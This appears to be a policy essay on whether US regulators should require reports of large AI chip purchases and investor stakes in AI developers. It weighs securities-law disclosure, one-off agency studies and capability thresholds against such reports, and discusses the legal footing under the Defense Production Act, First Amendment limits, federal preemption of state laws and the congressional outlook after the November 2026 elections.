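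Public filings cover AI spending unevenly. Listed companies announce important events on Form 8-K, normally within four business days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examines 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies from November 2022 to September 2025. Many announced agreements, including cloud and compute commitments, but few discussed risks. Of the filings whose tone a small language model could classify, about two-thirds were positive. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Google together made fewer than 1% of the filings, although they account for much of the spending. A supervisor who relied on 8-Ks would see many small companies' contracts but could miss some of the largest contracts.

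Investor reports would add most to what is known about control and competition. Anthropic's prospectus named Amazon and Google as large holders, but their shares carry no votes, so Anthropic could probably leave both out of next year's ownership table. A private developer may not publish an ownership table.

### Objections and replies

Filing would cost very little compared with the chips. By the 2024 proposal's estimates, a company would spend about $67,000 a year on its reports. Renting 16,000 H100s costs about $273 million a year, roughly 4,000 times as much.

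A new laboratory might worry more about who reads the form, because an investor who wants to stay anonymous could instead back a laboratory in a country without the rule. A start-up also has fewer other sources of money than Anthropic does. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI. Confidential filing would reduce it, and so would requiring investor reports only from laboratories that have already passed the purchase threshold, because most early backers invest before then.

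Open-source projects pose another difficulty, which the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* raised in response to the 2024 proposal. Volunteers in several countries may build a model that nobody clearly owns or possesses. Questions about who holds the model weights and how they are protected could discourage people who have no lawyers to help them answer. This is a fair objection to reports on models, but it hardly affects reports on purchases, because 16,000 chips always have an owner.

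#### Trade secrets and the security of sites

Rivals could learn from a chip order when a developer expects its next large training run, which chips it prefers and what discount it obtained. Delaying publication helps only if the delay is long enough. Suppose a developer signs a contract in January 2027 for chips it will start using that December. If the agency publishes every report after 12 months, rivals can read this one a month after the chips are first used, possibly before the developer has finished training on them. Counting the 12 months from first use would be safer. Prices could stay confidential permanently, because supervisors need them but the public mostly doesn't.

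A list of sites would also help anyone who wanted to steal model weights or attack a data centre. Satellite images and company announcements already reveal most large sites, but a full register would show how many chips each site holds, who uses them and when more will arrive.

The government's record on protecting sensitive files is worrying. In 2015 the federal personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. But with perhaps a hundred filers, an agency could keep compute reports on a system with no internet connection. It also doesn't need to collect floor plans or descriptions of security measures, which would help an attacker most.

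#### False reassurance

Officials may receive the right information and still not act on it. Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to a *New York Times* account cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents investigated it for months before the department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce didn't add the company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, until 23 November 2026. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Whatever the reason for the delay, the agents would have learned little from a purchase report that they didn't already suspect.

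A register can mislead when every well-known company has filed, because the list looks complete even if other holders are missing. The agency could guard against this by regularly publishing the share of sellers' deliveries that it could not match to a holder's report. A figure of 2% would give officials some confidence in the register, while 20% would mean they were missing a great deal.

#### Duplication

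Anthropic is now a listed company and must publish regular accounts and announce important events, which makes part of any new report redundant. But those documents are for shareholders, so they give costs and commitments in dollars, and securities law has no general requirement to state the number, speed and location of a company's chips. A listed company could attach its existing filings for the items that overlap and add only the technical details.

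Publicly listed companies also disclose less about individual deals than one might expect. Google and Amazon, for example, report their Anthropic contracts vaguely. The objection would be much stronger if securities law required suppliers to report each large compute contract separately.

### Three alternatives

#### Report by model performance

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, agreed that the government should collect data on the AI industry but disagreed about what should trigger reporting. It argued that a model that needed little compute but performed very well could be more dangerous than a larger one, so it wanted thresholds based on what models can do, revised as those abilities change. It pointed out that another part of the Commerce Department, the AI Safety Institute, had already drafted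 guidelines for assessing models by their capabilities.

Performance tests work better than compute for deciding which finished models need attention, but they can't replace a purchase threshold because there is nothing to test when a company orders chips. A developer might also put off the tests that would bring it under the rule. Performance tests fit better as the second stage that Heim and Koessler had in mind.

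#### Report what matters to investors

Strauss and colleagues would rely on securities law. Listed companies must often decide whether information is "material", meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both its probability and its size. The researchers want the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to explain how this applies to AI, add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, and require a section on AI in annual reports. That section would cover dependence on outside suppliers, including dependence on a single cloud company.

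Their model is the SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks, which they think made companies' reports faster and easier to compare. They prefer this approach to "arbitrary technical thresholds" because investors, courts and boards already understand it. It would also cover events that a purchase report leaves out, such as a sudden loss of computing capacity.

Materiality depends on the size of the company, which makes it a poor test for which compute deals to disclose. Suppose a cloud company with annual profits of $100 billion rents 16,000 H100s to a new laboratory for $273 million a year. The contract is worth about 0.3% of the cloud company's profits, so few of its shareholders would care. The deal is very important to the laboratory, but the laboratory has no public shareholders to tell, so the public might not hear of it from either side.

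Strauss and colleagues recognised the problem with private companies and blamed the 2012 JOBS Act for letting large ones avoid registration. They would count the investors behind a pooled vehicle separately, instead of treating the vehicle as one shareholder. They would also cap fundraising under Regulation D, the usual exemption for private share sales, at perhaps $1 billion over a company's lifetime or 250 shareholders. Beyond that, the company would have to register and report publicly.

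Anthropic's February 2026 round was 30 times that limit. A new laboratory that raised $3 billion this way to buy chips would have to register, possibly before ordering them, so the cap might take effect earlier than a purchase threshold. But registration is a much heavier duty, because a registered company must publish audited accounts and keep reporting. A laboratory might also avoid it by raising money abroad or under another exemption.

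#### Order a one-off study

An agency can also send detailed questions to selected companies, as the Federal Trade Commission did for three AI partnerships. Officials can ask for the contracts, follow up on strange answers and change the questions next time. Agencies still use this method; in November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defence, according to Newsroom America.

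The main weakness is that the agency has to know whom to ask. BIS's 2024 survey, for example, could not have reached a laboratory that BIS did not know about. Studies are also slow, and a year passed between the Commission's orders and its report. Federal law also normally requires an agency to get clearance from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies, though this rule would apply to a permanent reporting form too.

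The table compares the approaches for a laboratory, a cloud company and a fund:

| Approach | New laboratory with $3 billion of chips and no model | Cloud company that rents out 100,000 H100s | Sovereign fund with $5 billion in a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute report | Covered from the order | Covered | Not covered |
| Investor report | Its large backers file | Not covered, unless it also invests | Covered |
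| Model performance | Not covered until it has a model | Not covered | Not covered |
| Materiality | Covered only once it is registered | Covered for contracts important to its shareholders | Named only if the developer has to name it |
| One-off study | Covered if the agency knows about it | Covered if asked | Covered if asked and within US jurisdiction |

A study would probably serve financial supervisors best, because they need to understand complicated contracts among companies they can already name. It would do little for early warning unless the agency already had sellers' delivery records and could use them to identify which companies to question.

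### A public register, a confidential filing or both

Large-shareholder reports are public, while merger filings are confidential. Journalists, researchers and competitors can spot errors in a public register, and an agency can't ignore a report without others noticing. If filings are confidential, officials can ask for prices, delivery dates and customers' names, which companies would fight hard to keep out of a public document.

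Recent proposals for AI developers combine the two. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover developers that have begun training a 10^26-operation model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report each quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, including the share of compute that AI systems used for autonomous work. They would have four business days to report a material change.

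ARI would keep these filings confidential and exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests. The public would get aggregate reports from the government and summaries of the filings on safety and oversight. The plan doesn't ask for chip orders, but they would make its main measure, the percentage of compute devoted to autonomous research, more useful. A developer that devotes 10% of a million H100s to autonomous research uses twice as many chips for it as one that devotes 50% of 100,000, so an official who saw only the percentages could easily worry about the wrong company.

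The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a public registry of large developers and published reports, from which companies could remove trade secrets and security details. Reports of critical safety incidents would go to one Commerce Department official, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports too. Adding recipients would let more people act on a report but would also increase the risk of a leak.

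Confidentiality also has legal limits. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information, and the Supreme Court read that exemption fairly broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A company that had announced a deal in a press release might still lose the exemption for some of the details. Congress could avoid this dispute by writing an exemption into the reporting law. Companies still could not count on Congress itself to keep the filings secret, as the release of the China licence records showed.

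A split system could give each group what it needs:

| Purpose | Who should see the full filing | What the public should see |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | One agency with technical staff | Number of filers and total compute, after a delay |
| Tracing chips | Export-control officials | Share of deliveries with no matching holder |
| Control and competition | Competition agencies | Names of large investors and the size of their stakes |
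| Financial stability | Financial supervisors | Total lending and guarantees, by type of institution |

If two companies own most of the chips in a category, each can subtract its own from the published total and estimate what the other has. The agency would have to merge small categories or publish their totals later.

The case for naming large investors is stronger than the case for publishing chip orders. The public can already find out who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares, and it has about as much reason to know who holds a non-voting stake worth $50 billion. A future chip delivery is more sensitive, and few members of the public would have a use for the delivery date.

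### The legal footing

#### The Defense Production Act

The Biden administration required AI reports under the Defense Production Act, and members of Congress objected almost immediately. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, said the order "moves us into a permission based approval process", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise".

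Khan was right about what the order did, since no company needed approval to train a model or build a cluster. But according to Lawfare, the Biden administration gathered information under Title VII of the Act, and Title I of the same Act gives the government a much stronger power, to compel companies to accept its contracts and put them first. In 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, apparently threatened to use Title I in a dispute over AI safety guardrails. A company might reasonably worry that its reports under Title VII would help officials decide when to use Title I.

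The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and limited government, went further in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, urging Congress to tighten the Act's definitions because successive administrations had read them more and more broadly. The group feared companies would invest less in new technology if a president could so easily bring an industry under the Act.

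A more practical problem is that most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. A few parts are permanent, including foreign-investment review, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* explains, but the power to conduct surveys is not. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, but it lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. If the quarterly notices proposed in 2024 had been in force, one would have been due on 15 October 2025, when Commerce's authority to demand it would have been doubtful.

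Congress later extended the Act to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). On 2 September, the president signed a stopgap funding law that runs to 11 December (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included another extension of the Act, probably also to 11 December.

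A House bill would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031. The Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Even with a five-year extension, the Act would be a weak basis for a permanent register. It also suits reporting on chip purchases better than reporting on investments, because a computing cluster is plainly industrial capacity, while a pension fund's non-voting shares are only distantly related to it. Congress would do better to pass a separate reporting law.

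#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies disclose information. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are fairly lenient when a rule requires "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's own services. The requirement must also be reasonably related to the government's purpose and not unduly burdensome. *Zauderer* concerned advertising, and judges disagree about how far the test extends beyond it.

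The wording of the form could therefore matter. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected a requirement that some companies say their products had not been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a reference to minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges saw this statement as more than a neutral fact. The number of chips in a building is much closer to a neutral fact, so a requirement to report it would be harder to challenge than a requirement to write about whether those chips might contribute to a catastrophe.

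Companies have a weaker case against disclosure if only officials read the report. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the same court ruled against an investment manager that objected to reporting its holdings to the SEC. The judges stressed that the audience was the agency rather than the public.

Keeping filings confidential doesn't guarantee that a disclosure rule will survive in court. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors. California had promised to keep the names private but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the forms online, and it rarely used the forms to start investigations. Investors seeking a profit have a weaker claim to anonymity than people who support a cause, so a court might well treat them differently. Still, an agency would have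 a stronger case if it collected few reports, read them and kept them secure.

#### Federal moves against state laws

States could set their own thresholds, but the federal government has been trying to restrict their AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

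Governors and lawmakers of both parties questioned the order's legal basis, partly because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws that conflict with it. None of these moves had produced a statute overriding state law by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

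Federal pressure can work without a legal ruling. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier developers. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act could override state laws directly. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. A state law requiring cloud companies to report their chips would probably survive, because a company that only rents out chips is not a developer. It is less clear whether New York's ownership statement would survive, because it applies only to developers, but a list of shareholders has little to do with catastrophic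 risk.

On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan proposed changing this clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect the public more than the federal act would stand. A state duty to report chip orders might then survive even for developers, since the federal bill has no equivalent. But the published outline does not specify who would decide which law is more protective.

The technology industry wants one national rule. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued that conflicting state laws burden small businesses most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035. Under its own assumptions, about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

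The estimate has little bearing on a form that perhaps a hundred large companies would file. The argument about consistency is stronger. If California set its threshold in chips, Texas in megawatts and New York in dollars, the same order could require three reports on three dates, and no state would see a national company's total. A federal threshold would avoid this, but only if Congress set one before barring the states from setting their own.

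### After the elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will be four short. To override a presidential veto with every member voting, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Any reporting law will therefore need some Republican support, and much more if the president vetoes it.

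Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The reported changes don't cover chip purchases or outside investors, but they show that lawmakers are willing to add disclosure duties, and a requirement to report compute purchases could fit into the same bill.

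Chip controls may come sooner. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill at the end of 2026. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are. If Congress made this a legal requirement and had the results sent to BIS, officials would have the start of a register of chips abroad, but still none for chips in the United States.

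On the financial side, Elizabeth Warren is likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee and could give her AI Bubble Transparency Act a hearing, although the bill would still need the same number of votes on the Senate floor.

States may act faster than Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, and Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, plans to reintroduce it. A state could require reports from large data centres within its borders, where it already deals with the operators over land, power and taxes. It would have much more trouble counting the chips a company has elsewhere.

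Congressional committees don't need a new law to start collecting information. Democrats have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's chip exports, and from January they will control the committees that issue subpoenas. A committee could demand a list of Nvidia's hundred largest customers, with the number of chips delivered to each. The list would not be updated, and members might publish it, but it would show how many buyers a given threshold would cover.
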